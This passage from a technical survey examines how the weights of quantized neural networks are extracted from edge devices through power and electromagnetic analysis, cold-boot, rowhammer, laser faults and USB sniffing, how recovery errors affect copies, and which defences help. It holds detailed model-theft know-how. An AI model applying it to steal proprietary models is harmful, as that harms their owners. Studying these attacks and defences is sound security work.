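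The top bit is also the sign, which is useful on its own. If the weights follow a normal distribution, an attacker who knows only the signs can set every magnitude to the average, 24. The noise is then 36% of the signal variance, compared with 100% if the attacker sets every weight to zero.

A few deliberately chosen errors can do far more harm than this calculation predicts. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) lists a simulated attack on ResNet image classifiers that needs only about ten bit flips. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which changing tens of weights out of millions ruined a network. Those attackers searched for the most damaging bits. Recovery errors are not chosen for the damage they do, so a copy can usually tolerate many more of them.

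Errors in early layers matter more because those layers are small. In the eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier that Qaiss and colleagues attacked in simulation, the first layer has 864 weights and the largest has 262,144. The noise formula depends on the share of wrong weights within a layer, so nine errors in the first layer add as much noise to that layer as about 2,700 errors of the same size add to the largest. Every later layer also depends on the first layer's output. However, the first layer is usually the easiest to recover.

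The last layer of the same classifier has only 128 weights for each category, or 0.02% of the total. Qaiss and colleagues matched the original's accuracy with 5,000 traces, but their copies made with 6,000 and 7,000 traces were noticeably less accurate because the attack had reversed the sign of every weight for one category.

Qaiss and colleagues recovered many weights incorrectly in the second-to-last layer of VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, yet the copy matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%. Those weights multiply inputs that are zero for every picture in the attack, so their values make no difference. They could matter for unusual pictures that make those inputs nonzero.

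Biases need a separate calculation because a wrong bias adds the same error to every sum the neuron computes. A neuron with 100 inputs of typical size 50 and weights of typical size 30 has a typical sum of 30 × 50 × √100 = 15,000. A bias error of 500 hardly affects a sum of that size, but an error of 26,000, the average in the GoogleNet copy that failed, is larger than the sum.

### When errors are not independent

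Doubling errors break the independence assumption because each error equals the weight itself. If the attack doubles a random fifth of the weights, the neuron's sum grows by 20% on average. This growth is a change of scale, and only the rest of the error acts as noise, with about 11% of the enlarged signal's variance. Doubling also can't affect positive weights above 63. The 20% in the table is therefore pessimistic, although the change of scale can still do harm, as a wrong multiplier does.

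The formula can also greatly underestimate the error. After a ReLU, no input is negative, so weight errors with the same sign add up. Suppose all 100 weights of the neuron above are one step too high and all its inputs are 50. The sum is then off by 5,000, a third of its typical size. If the sign of each error were random, the sum would typically be off by 500. The formula gives 0.11% in both cases, but the squared error in the first case is 100 times that.

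An attacker can accidentally cause such errors when breaking ties. Qaiss and colleagues always chose the largest of the tied candidates, so every wrong choice made the recovered weight too high.

### Reading weights from frozen memory

In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of errors in weights read from a real device. They used a cold-boot attack, which relies on chilled memory keeping most of its contents for a while after the power goes off, rather than power or electromagnetic measurements. The target was a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that used OpenVINO to load networks onto Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. They cooled its memory to −30 °C with an air duster, restarted the Pi from their own memory card and copied what remained in memory. Encrypting the model file did not protect the model because OpenVINO had to decrypt the file before loading it.

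The attack recovered the architecture every time and got about 0.04% of the weights wrong. Six CIFAR-10 classifiers lost at most 0.5% of their accuracy in relative terms, so an accuracy of 80% would fall to 79.6% at worst. Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote did not help, because the errors mostly occurred in the same places.

The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, so one wrong exponent bit can multiply a weight by an enormous factor, which cannot happen in INT8. Won and colleagues corrected the worst cases by halving any weight outside the range from −5 to 5 until it fell inside.

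Won and colleagues also studied the higher error rates of earlier cold-boot attacks, in which 1% of the 1 bits turned into 0 and 0.1% of the 0 bits turned into 1. If half the bits are 1, about 16% of 32-bit weights contain an error. The copies lost up to 70% of their accuracy, so a model with 80% accuracy would fall to 24%. The researchers did not test INT8, but the same rates would damage only about 4% of INT8 weights. By the formula above, the noise would be about 13% of the signal variance in the example layer.

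They repaired the damaged copies with knowledge distillation, training each copy to reproduce the output probabilities of the victim's network. The attacker must therefore be able to query the device and see these probabilities, but doesn't need labelled pictures. With 10,000 unlabelled pictures from a similar collection, the copies' relative accuracy loss fell to between 3% and 8%.

Won and colleagues compared this with training the same architectures from scratch on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures:

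| Method | Relative accuracy loss |
|---|---|
| Distillation, starting from the damaged weights | 3% to 7% |
| Training from scratch | 34% to 36% for three networks |

The published losses for the other three networks trained from scratch are between 27 and 45. The scale cannot exceed 1, so these figures may be percentages. Another set of results gives losses of 4% to 11% for what appears to be the same distillation test.

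The comparison also does not show how much the recovered weights contributed. Unlike the model trained from scratch, the distilled model started from those weights and was also trained on the victim's output probabilities. Distilling into a network with random weights would have separated the two effects.

### Filling in missing bits by training

Rakin and colleagues worked with 8-bit weights, but they attacked a desktop computer running PyTorch, not an edge device. They used rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses one row of memory to disturb cells in adjacent rows. Whether a vulnerable cell flips depends on the bits beside it, so the attacker can infer a bit of the victim's weights by checking whether a neighbouring cell in their own memory flips.

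After 4,000 rounds, the attack had recovered about 90% of the top bits of ResNet-18's 11 million weights, and all eight bits of 55% to 63% of the weights. Collecting only the top bits took 10.4 days, and collecting all eight took 17.3 days.

Each known bit narrows the range of a weight. If the top bit is 0, the weight lies between 0 and 127, and if the next bit is also 0, it lies between 0 and 63. Rakin and colleagues trained a substitute model on about 8% of the original training data (4,096 labelled images for CIFAR-10). They fixed the weights they knew completely, kept each partly known weight within its range, and pulled it towards the middle. They removed both constraints on the partly known weights for the last few rounds of training. The attacker did not need the victim model's outputs.

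Hector and colleagues used the same training method, also with 8% of the data, for 8-bit networks on microcontrollers. They obtained the bits through a safe-error attack, in which a laser forces one bit of a stored weight to 1 as the chip reads it. If the output changes, the bit was 0. Otherwise, it was either 1 or too unimportant to affect the output. To resolve some of these unclear cases, they assumed that if changing a low bit affects the output, changing a higher bit of the same weight should too. If forcing the higher bit to 1 had no effect, it was therefore probably 1 already. In simulation, this rule raised the share of recovered bits from 47% to 80% for their CIFAR-10 network.

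Together, the two studies show what recovery and training each contribute:

| Network | Recovered bits, no training | Training, no recovered bits | Both | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (Rakin and colleagues) | Not reported | 72.68% | 89.15% | 93.16% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 (Rakin and colleagues) | Not reported | 70.90% | 84.67% | 89.96% |
| ResNeXt-50, 100 categories (Rakin and colleagues) | Not reported | 32.81% | 59.80% | 69.70% |
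| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 (Hector and colleagues) | 26.02% | Not reported | 75.27% | 79.40% |
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits (Hector and colleagues) | 75.78% | Not reported | 92.93% | 94.94% |

For ResNet-18, the stolen bits raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points over what an attacker could achieve with only the training pictures and the architecture. Almost all of that gain came from the top bits, which alone gave 88.65%. Adding the lower bits helped VGG-11 more, raising its accuracy from 79.84% to 84.67%. Hector and colleagues cite slightly different results for *DeepSteal*, including 89.59% for ResNet-18.

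The attacker knew at least 90% of the small convolutional network's top bits and filled in the unknown bits at random. The resulting model was almost useless before training. Training raised its accuracy by 49 points, but Hector and colleagues do not report how accurate a network trained on the same pictures would be without any stolen bits.

They also tested how the result depends on the share of top bits recovered:

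| Top bits recovered | CIFAR-10 network, accuracy after training | Digit network, accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75.27% | 92.93% |
| 80% | 69.36% | 92.09% |
| 70% | 54.59% | 90.52% |
| 60% | 40.55% | 64.50% |

The digit network lost little accuracy until more than 30% of the top bits were missing, while the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined at a much lower percentage. A safe limit for one network may therefore be too high for another. Neither network had biases, so these results don't show how bias errors affect accuracy.

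All these accuracies come from simulated faults. On hardware, Hector and colleagues attacked a smaller digit-recognition network on a Cortex-M3 microcontroller and recovered 90% of the top bits in about three hours. They knew the network, used a signal to time the laser and turned off compiler optimization. They do not report the accuracy of a substitute model built from those bits.

This kind of repair is harder after correlation power analysis. After a memory or laser attack, the attacker knows which bits are still missing, whereas correlation gives a guess for every weight without showing which guesses are wrong. In a 2026 experiment, Qaiss and colleagues therefore repaired whole layers. They kept the layers up to the point where recovery failed, replaced the rest with random weights and trained the network on labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed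 to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The experiment used 16-bit floating-point networks and simulated traces without noise.

### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal behaviour

Training on labelled pictures teaches a copy the correct answers, including those that the original gets wrong. It can therefore raise accuracy without making the copy more like the original. Apart from fidelity, both studies measured how well adversarial examples transfer. They used the copy to make the examples, then showed them to the original. The lower the original's accuracy on these pictures, the more useful the copy is for attacking it:

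| Copy | Accuracy of copy | Accuracy of original | Fidelity | Original's accuracy on examples made with the copy | Original's accuracy on examples made with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 89.15% | 93.16% | 90.64% | 1.89% | 0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 84.67% | 89.96% | 86.55% | 17.2% | 4.63% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 99.57% | 99.05% | 98.77% | 43.5% | 4.32% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 75.27% | 79.40% | 85.58% | 1.83% | 0.42% |

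The small convolutional network's copy is only 4 percentage points less accurate than the original but classifies more than 14% of the pictures differently. The traffic-sign copy is slightly more accurate than the original, but the original correctly classifies 43.5% of the adversarial examples made with the copy. The copy would therefore work well as a product but would be of limited use for attacking the original. The stolen bits added little to its accuracy, since training without them reached 98.67%.

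To make an adversarial example, the attacker calculates how each pixel affects the copy's error and shifts the pixels to increase that error. The example transfers if the same changes also mislead the original. Transfer therefore measures whether the two networks respond similarly to small changes to a picture, while fidelity compares their answers on unaltered pictures.

Good transfer does not prove that an attacker recovered any weights, because separately trained networks often share weaknesses. Rakin and colleagues report that adversarial examples made with a substitute of a different design, Inception-V1, and no stolen bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.47%. Examples from a substitute with the correct architecture but no stolen bits reduced it only to 62.58%, so knowing the architecture does not guarantee better transfer.

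Won and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from the original to the copy. At the low error rate, 97.66% of the examples transferred. After heavy damage and distillation, the rate fell to 82% with very small changes to the pictures and 89% with larger ones. Transfer from the copy to the original also got worse in the networks that Qaiss and colleagues partly recovered, as they retrained more layers.

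Even very small weight errors can matter for some uses. Won and colleagues tried model inversion, which uses a network to generate pictures resembling its training data. The original network correctly classified 91% of the pictures generated from its own weights. Its accuracy on pictures generated from copies with the low error rate ranged from 0% to 87%, depending on where the errors fell, and was on average 47% lower in relative terms.

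## How much has been recovered from real edge hardware?

On commercial graphics processors, the published attacks stop after the first or second layer. The most parameters any of them recovered is 9,564, about 0.14% of the number in GoogleNet. Horvath and colleagues, who recovered those parameters, thought that a well-funded company or state could extract a full model. But Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that attack, argue that more traces and better equipment are unlikely to be enough.

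### Why networks resist an attack that works on ciphers

Qaiss and colleagues simulated correlation power analysis without measurement noise on AES, a standard cipher, and on neural networks. They recovered the full AES key from fewer than ten traces, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly in an eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 half-precision weights.

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, 9.7 million and 11 million, but ResNet-18 has 21 layers instead of 11 and needed more than ten times as many traces, so the number of weights does not explain the gap. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. They compared only three networks and have only a lower bound for one of them, but the number of traces also rose steeply from layer to layer within VGG-11.

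They trace the difficulty partly to the arithmetic. AES passes each byte through a substitution table that scrambles it, so a slightly wrong guess at the key produces a very different predicted signal. A network mostly multiplies and adds, so a slightly wrong weight gives a slightly wrong sum, and the predicted signal is often almost the same as for the correct weight.

Another cause, described in the second section, is that the values become less varied in deeper layers, whereas a cipher's intermediate values look random throughout.

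Half-precision rounding makes it even harder to tell a weight from the next representable number. The two gave the same product for about a quarter of the inputs. At the second weight of a filter, about half of the running sums were identical, and towards the end of long filters nearly all were.

INT8 networks avoid this rounding problem, but they should still lose variety in deeper layers, because that loss comes from the network's computations rather than its number format.

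Convolutional layers apply each weight at many positions in the image, so an attacker can recover some of the lost variety in inputs by choosing among those positions. The input is almost always zero at some positions but changes from picture to picture at others. When Qaiss and colleagues used one fixed position, 40,000 traces did not produce a working copy of VGG-11. When they chose the position with the most distinct inputs for each weight, the copy matched the original's accuracy. The same method still failed in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, after about 2,400 GPU hours that cost more than $5,000. On a real device, the attacker would also have to find the moment in the trace that corresponds to each chosen position.

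The number of traces needed also depends on the leakage model. For the eight-layer classifier, the Hamming distance between successive sums gave an accurate copy with 5,000 traces, while the Hamming weight of each sum needed 20,000. At these numbers of traces, adversarial examples made with the copies fooled the original about as often as examples made with the original's weights.

### Adding the noise of a real board

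All of these results assume perfect measurements. Qaiss and colleagues also simulated the earlier attack on a Jetson board, with the 850 bits of noise needed to match its success rate. Following that attack, they used randomly chosen weights and gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights and inputs. They then kept the noise and the 12.24 million traces, but switched to a trained network and natural images, and made the attacker rely on the weights already recovered:

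| Simulated attack on EfficientNet | First-layer weights recovered exactly | Second-layer weights recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, correct earlier values supplied | 85.76% | 76.39% |
| Trained weights, earlier values from the attack itself | 33.9% | 1.74% |

The eight-layer classifier gave a similar result, with 38.3% of the first layer recovered exactly. These simulations suggest that the attack on the Jetson board would have done much worse against a real product than its published results imply. But several conditions changed at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from errors spreading and how much from the trained weights.

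The percentages include only weights recovered with every bit correct. A half-precision weight that is wrong only in its last bit counts as a failure, even though the error hardly changes the output, so a first layer recovered at 33.9% could still be usable. The second layer, at 1.74%, is much less likely to be usable, and Qaiss and colleagues expect attempts to extract the whole network to fail at this noise level.

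The noise level is itself an estimate, because it could not be calculated directly from the earlier measurements. It also applies only to one probe, one board and one way of predicting the signal. An attacker who predicts more of the chip's activity would have less unexplained noise.

### What came off the Jetson boards

The attack they used for comparison was BarraCUDA, which targeted two Jetson boards running TensorRT. Horvath and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Their October 2024 preprint gives these results for a modified version of the image classifier EfficientNet-B0:

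| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Half precision | INT8 |
| Graphics processor | 128 cores, 920 MHz | 1,024 cores, 625 MHz |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Layers | 2 | 1 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record and align traces | 11 to 12 days | 2 days |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Biases | Recovered | Not recovered |

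The researchers removed the heatsinks, cooled the boards with a fan and placed an electromagnetic probe between capacitors near the chip. They did not need to open the chip, but they did need to do profiling on a second board.

The total of 9,564 is hard to compare with other counts. In the reconstruction by Qaiss and colleagues, the first two layers contain 864 and 288 weights, or 1,152 together, so the larger total presumably comes from a differently built version of the network. The reconstruction also suggests that 12.24 million traces would not recover every weight, which is consistent with the preprint's maximum of 20 million.

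The network's weights were random, so it could not classify anything, and a copy would have had no meaningful accuracy to measure. The experiment shows that individual parameters leak from a busy graphics processor, but not how well a stolen model would work.

On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues also recovered half-precision biases. EfficientNet's convolutions normally have no biases, so the researchers added some to the first layer for the test. In a finished product, a converter that folds batch normalization into the convolutions would add them anyway. For one bias, the correct value ranked first among the candidates within 5 million traces.

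The researchers could not recover the INT8 model's biases because TensorRT kept them as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and they lacked the computing capacity to test all 4.3 billion possible values. A staged search like the one in *Guess My Weight* might work, although the graphics processor is much noisier than a microcontroller. Attackers cannot move on to the second layer until they recover these biases.

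NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. That advice works for a company that keeps its Jetson boards in a locked building, but it is of little use to one that sells them inside a camera, because an attacker can buy the camera.

### Four weights in one sum

The INT8 attack stopped after one layer mainly because of the instruction that the Orin Nano uses for 8-bit arithmetic. That instruction multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the four products to the running sum in one step, so the individual products never appear in the register that the attacker observes.

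Suppose the running sum is 100 and the next four weights are 5, −3, 8 and 6:

| Four inputs | What the instruction adds | New sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 7, 2 | 50 − 12 + 56 + 12 = 106 | 206 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 0, 4, 0, 0 | −12 | 88 |

With the inputs in the first row, the attacker must guess all four weights together to predict the new sum, which gives 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) combinations. With three inputs set to zero, only one weight affects the sum, so there are 256 candidates. Doing this for each of the four weights takes 1,024 guesses in total.

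The main difficulty with the larger search is computing time. By the rough formula in the third section, 4.3 billion candidates need only about four times as many traces as 256. But Horvath and colleagues took six minutes to test about 35,000 candidates for one half-precision weight, and at that speed, testing 4.3 billion would take about 500 days for each group of four weights.

The first layer is easier to recover because an image has few channels. The input in the INT8 experiment had only one channel, so each sum depended on a single new weight. A colour image has three, so each step would normally involve three weights and 16.8 million combinations. An attacker could avoid this by setting two of the channels to zero, if the device allows such exact control over its input.

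They also tested a fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons. By setting three of every four inputs to zero, they recovered weights with about 300,000 traces on average. All 512 neurons receive the same inputs, so the attacker can reuse the traces for every neuron.

The attacker can't directly choose the inputs to deeper layers, so Horvath and colleagues propose recording many runs with random inputs and keeping those in which the right three values are zero. NVIDIA's number format has no zero point, so a zero from ReLU is also the integer 0. If half of a layer's inputs are zero, independently of each other, one run in eight has zeros in all three places. Collecting 300,000 usable traces would then take 2.4 million runs. Once the first weight is known, only two other inputs have to be zero, so one run in four is usable.

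The number of runs needed rises quickly as zero inputs become rarer. If only one input in ten is zero, the attacker needs 300 million runs for the first weight in each group. But more zeros don't always help, because the target weight's own input must be nonzero.

Horvath and colleagues also suggest solving systems of equations for the first layer to find images that force the chosen values to zero. They have not shown that this works in deeper layers. Both methods require accurate weights, biases and scales for all earlier layers, because otherwise the attacker cannot tell which inputs are zero.

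### What extracting a whole network would cost

At five minutes per INT8 weight, recovering GoogleNet's 6.8 million parameters would take 34 million minutes, or about 65 years on one machine. Different filters in a layer do not depend on each other, so the work is easy to divide, and a hundred machines would need about eight months.

Qaiss and colleagues quote $17.27 an hour for a server with eight graphics processors. At that price, 65 machine-years of computing would cost about $1.2 million, which is relatively little for a large company.

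This estimate assumes that every weight is as easy to recover as those in the first layer, which the four-weight problem makes unlikely. It also leaves out the time needed to take measurements and correct mistakes. Testing all 4.3 billion combinations for each of 1.7 million groups of four weights, at 500 days per group, would take more than 2 million machine-years.

The computation can take less than five minutes, however. The failed extraction of ResNet-18 in simulation took less than a second per weight on similar hardware. It used fewer traces than the hardest weights on the Orin Nano needed, and each simulated trace contained a single value for each weight, at a known moment. A cleaner signal could therefore save an attacker computing time as well as measuring time.

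### A better leakage model for the same board

*Kraken* (2026) tried to get a cleaner signal from the Jetson Orin Nano. It attacked TensorRT programs that use the chip's Tensor Cores, which are built to multiply matrices. Larger networks rely on these cores because they are faster than the general-purpose cores targeted in the earlier attack.

One Tensor Core instruction combines the same weights with 16 different sets of inputs. An attacker who predicts only one of the 16 resulting sums treats the other 15 as noise, although they depend on the same secret. The researchers instead added up all 16 predictions:

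predicted signal = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

where each HD is the Hamming distance between the old and new value of one sum. If the 16 changes are independent and equally large, their total has 16 times the variance of a single change. In a noisy measurement, the correlation then rises by a factor of √16 = 4, and the number of traces needed falls by a factor of 16.

The target was a small network with two convolutional layers. The researchers recovered all 288 INT8 weights of its first layer. They left biases out of the attack and did not recover the second layer, so they had no complete copy to measure for accuracy.

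The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. The researchers contrast their result with the "millions" of traces that the earlier attack needed, but that attack also averaged about 300,000 for INT8 weights, and its figure of 3 million was a maximum. The new attack therefore needed about a third as many traces if its average was 100,000, and about the same number if it was 300,000. The experiments also used different clock speeds, probes and parts of the chip, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the new model.

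Combining several moments in the same trace helped further, because a convolution uses each weight repeatedly and so leaks it more than once per run. The researchers added the signals from different moments, squared the result and compared it with the sum of the corresponding predictions. With three moments combined, the correct value of one weight ranked first among the candidates after just over 10,000 traces.

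Even with these gains, the attack still needs some inputs to be zero. A Tensor Core result can depend on up to 16 weights, which have 256¹⁶ possible combinations. In the layer under attack, each result depended on four weights, and the researchers set three inputs to zero to recover one weight at a time. If results in a deeper layer depended on all 16 weights and half of the layer's inputs were zero, only about one run in 33,000 would leave a single weight active.

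An attacker can also keep the other inputs constant instead of setting them to zero, so that their products add an unknown but constant amount to the sum. For INT8 weights in groups of four, the three other products can add up to about 98,000 different totals, so the attacker has to test about 25 million combinations of weight and total instead of 4.3 billion combinations of four weights. That would be feasible for a few weights, but in a deep layer it's also difficult to keep three inputs constant while the fourth changes.

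Qaiss and colleagues count this attack among those that assume earlier weights are known. If they are right, the 288 recovered weights do not show how an early mistake would affect later guesses. *Kraken* describes extracting every layer as an unsolved problem, largely because of the computing it requires.

The researchers also measured a desktop graphics card, an RTX 4090, from one metre away and through glass. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with 16-bit weights. With 2 million traces and seven neighbouring weights already known, the correct value of one weight ranked first among 5,106 candidates. The correct values of two other weights ranked fifth and twelfth. The researchers call this evidence of leakage, not yet a practical attack.

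### Parallel multipliers on FPGAs

The Jetson results look surprising because the Orin Nano still leaks with 1,024 cores, while Brosch and colleagues could no longer identify any weight on their FPGA once eight multipliers ran at the same time.

Part of the explanation is probably that the FPGA's multipliers all shared one input, while graphics processors often apply the same weight to different inputs at the same time. The shared input is why wrong guesses ranked above the right one and why more traces did not help. Activity from unrelated inputs behaves more like ordinary noise, which an attacker can average out with enough traces.

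Brosch and colleagues derived a formula for how the correct guess's correlation falls as the number of multipliers n increases. For the eighth weight of a neuron, it is

r = 0.482 × e^(−0.507n) + 0.393

The exponential term almost vanishes by n = 8, where r is about 0.40. The correct guess therefore keeps a substantial correlation however many multipliers run in parallel, but the attack fails because wrong guesses correlate even more strongly. In noise-free simulations, the attacker needed a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 0.045 on average, counting the neighbouring multipliers as noise.

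The limit of eight may differ on other chips or with a more localized probe. When Brosch and colleagues loaded the weights of a trained digit-recognition layer onto the FPGA, they got similar results, so the limit does not depend on the weights being random. But for the test on the eighth weight, they assumed the attacker already knew the first seven.

Arrays that feed different inputs to their multipliers can be easier to attack. Brosch and colleagues report that Yoshida and colleagues recovered 8-bit weights from a 3 × 3 array even though its multipliers worked in parallel. Li and colleagues recovered all nine weights from their own 3 × 3 grid. Both circuits ran at 25 MHz, far below the speed of the Jetson boards, and neither was a commercial accelerator.

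In 2024, Gongye, Luo and colleagues attacked a target closer to a real product, a commercial INT8 accelerator with an encrypted circuit design, running on an FPGA at 320 MHz. According to Brosch and colleagues, Gongye's team used electromagnetic traces to reveal the network's architecture and recovered weights from filters in the first two layers.

That attack worked despite the encrypted design, but only on filters with one input channel and one output channel, and only with all inputs except one set to zero. Filters with two channels were harder to attack because the accelerator processed several weights at once, and this parallelism prevented the researchers from extending the attack to ordinary filters. Parallelism also stopped the INT8 attacks on the Jetson boards.

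### The published results side by side

Batina and colleagues, who attacked a microcontroller, are the only researchers in this table who reported the accuracy of a complete INT8 copy. Their target was a much simpler chip, and later researchers dispute how much of the network they recovered.

| Attack and device | Runtime | Number format | Parameters recovered | Traces | Accuracy of a complete copy measured? |
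|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, Jetson Nano | TensorRT | Half precision | 9,564 from two layers | Up to 20 million | No, random weights |
| Horvath and colleagues, Jetson Orin Nano | TensorRT | INT8 | 316 from one layer, no biases | About 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | No, random weights |
| *Kraken*, Jetson Orin Nano | TensorRT on Tensor Cores | INT8 | 288 from one layer | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | No |
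| Brosch and colleagues, FPGA with one multiplier | None, custom circuit | INT8 | First two weights of a neuron | About 20,000 | No |
| Li and colleagues, FPGA with nine multipliers | None, custom circuit | INT8 | 9 | 40,000 | No |
| Gongye and colleagues, commercial accelerator on an FPGA | Accelerator's own | INT8 | Single-channel filters in the first two layers | – | No complete copy |
| Batina and colleagues, Cortex-M3 microcontroller | CMSIS-NN | INT8 | Whole network, according to the researchers | 10,000 to 50,000 per weight | Yes, 78.11% against 78.47% for the original |

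## Which defences protect a quantized model on a device?

A manufacturer who wants to protect a quantized model has to add defences, because quantization does not keep the model secret and parallel hardware hinders side-channel measurements only as a side effect of its design. Encryption keeps the weights secret until the device decrypts them for use. Masking and shuffling, two techniques from cryptography, are meant to protect the weights while the chip computes.

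### Encrypting the file and the connection

Encrypting the model file stops anyone who unpacks the app or copies the device's storage from reading the weights. But the runtime has to decrypt the weights before the chip can use them, which is why the cold-boot attack could read them from memory. If the device has a separate accelerator, the decrypted weights also have to travel to it, and an attacker can read them on the way.

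In *Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*, Treff (2021) tapped the USB connection between a computer running OpenVINO and Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. OpenVINO compiles the network on the computer, then sends the layers, their settings, the weights and the biases to the stick in one unencrypted burst. Treff worked out the layout of this data, partly from OpenVINO's source code, and wrote a script that rebuilt a working model from the recording. An attacker doesn't have to run the network, because unplugging the stick and plugging it back in makes the computer send the model again.

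Treff tested the copy on all 70,000 images in a standard set of handwritten digits. The copy and the original gave different results for one image, a 9 that the original classified as a 4 by a margin of less than two percentage points. No power or electromagnetic attack described so far comes close to this fidelity. The network was small and used 16-bit floating-point numbers, but the format should matter little when the attacker copies the bytes instead of inferring them. A recording of an INT8 model should also contain the scales and biases, which are hard to recover from traces.

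Treff also measured the stick's power draw and electromagnetic emissions, which revealed far less than the cable did. A single trace was enough to recover the sequence of layers, but a statistical attack on one weight failed, and Treff ran out of time to find out why.

Encrypting the model file on the computer would not have prevented the USB attack. The manufacturer would have to encrypt the connection as well, which requires an accelerator that can store a key and decrypt what it receives. Treff did not test such a design. Treff also cites HERMES, an attack that rebuilt whole models from the unencrypted traffic between a computer's processor and its graphics card, so the problem is not limited to USB.

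### Running the network in an enclave

An enclave is a protected area of a program's memory that the processor keeps encrypted, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Unlike file encryption, it protects the model while the model is loaded in memory. Intel has discontinued its version, SGX, on consumer processors but still supports it on server chips, so most cameras and microcontrollers cannot use it.

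Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, ran a network with 11 inputs in an SGX enclave, using TensorFlow Lite's library for microcontrollers. They recovered all the weights and biases of its first layer, and some parameters of deeper layers under specific conditions. The attack required no physical access to the machine, but it did require full control of the operating system, which SGX is meant to withstand.

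The attack relies on activation functions that calculate an exponential. The code for the exponential takes different paths for different inputs. The attacker cannot read the enclave's memory but can interrupt the program after every instruction and see which pages of memory it touched, which reveals the path. In Intel's version of the function, the path changes at about 0.347 and again at about 1.040. Suppose a neuron passes its sum directly to this function, and the attacker varies one input while the others are zero. If the path changes at inputs of 0.493 and 1.879, the weight is

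(1.040 − 0.347) / (1.879 − 0.493) = 0.5

and the bias is 0.347 − 0.5 × 0.493, or about 0.1. The timing attack in *Leaky Nets* used crossing points in a similar way.

About 20 runs per weight gave an average error below 1%, and 55 runs gave more than five correct decimal places. Spielman and colleagues examined exponential code that works on floating-point numbers, so the result does not apply directly to INT8. An INT8 runtime can replace the exponential with a table of 256 one-byte results. The table fits in a single 4,096-byte page, so an attacker who sees only pages would probably learn nothing from it. ReLU needs no exponential, though it can leak if the compiler turns it into a branch.

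An enclave does not address power analysis, because the multipliers inside it still work with the true weights.

### Masking: splitting each weight into random parts

Masking splits a secret number into random parts, called shares, which reveal it only when combined. Take arithmetic modulo 256, in which 256 wraps around to 0. To split the weight 3, the chip draws a random number, say 200, and computes the other share as 3 − 200 = −197, which wraps around to 59. It then multiplies each share by the input separately:

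| | One share | Other share | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 200 | 59 | 259 → 3 |
| Weight times an input of 5 | 1,000 → 232 | 295 → 39 | 271 → 15 |

In the next run, the chip draws a new number. If it draws 17, the other share becomes 242. Over many runs, each share takes every value from 0 to 255 equally often, whatever the weight is, so the signal from either share alone doesn't correlate with any guess of the weight. An attacker can still combine the signals from the two moments when the chip handles the two shares, but this also combines their noise and usually takes many more traces. Splitting the weight into three shares forces the attacker to combine signals from three moments.

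Integers suit masking because integer addition wraps around without rounding, and every bit pattern is a valid share. With floating-point numbers, adding a large random number to a small weight would round away some of the weight's digits, and subtracting it later would not restore them. The modulus has to be as large as the accumulator's range so that the sums fit.

Multiplying weights by inputs takes more computation after the first layer. The inputs to later layers would reveal the earlier weights, so the chip has to split them into shares too. Multiplying a weight in two shares by an input in two shares takes four multiplications, and with three shares each it takes nine.

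ReLU is harder still because it needs the sign of the sum, and neither share contains it. For example, 3 was split into 200 and 59, while −3, which is 253 modulo 256, could be split into 200 and 53. Adding the shares would give the sign but expose the secret sum, so the chip has to work out the carries of that addition bit by bit on masked values, drawing new random numbers throughout.

Rescaling the sum to 8 bits causes similar trouble. The shares 232 and 39 represent 15 modulo 256, but halving them and rounding down gives 116 and 19, which add up to 135 instead of about 7. An INT8 network's number format therefore lets it do masked additions with little computation, but masking the rescaling step in every layer takes extra computation.

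The published overheads of masking are high. MaskedNet, an accelerator that Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu presented in 2020, uses masked adders and a masked ReLU. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again*, it doubles the computing time and needs 2.7 times as many look-up tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA. Extending the protection to the whole network raised the computing time to 3.5 times and the area to 5.9 times that of an unprotected design. Ganesan and colleagues give the same figure for area but report that such accelerators take at most 2.8 times as long. They also cite a masked accelerator by Maji and colleagues that needs only 1.4 times the computing time and 1.64 times the area, but it handles only fully connected layers.

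ModuloNET, a later design from Dubey's group, builds the network around modular arithmetic to make masking more efficient. *Make Shuffling Great Again* reports that other work later broke such an implementation using power leakage caused by heat. The proof that a single share reveals nothing does not cover physical effects that make the shares interact.

### Shuffling: changing the order of the multiplications

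Shuffling changes the order in which the chip processes the numbers, but not the numbers themselves. An integer sum is the same in any order, so the device can pick a new random order for every run without affecting the result.

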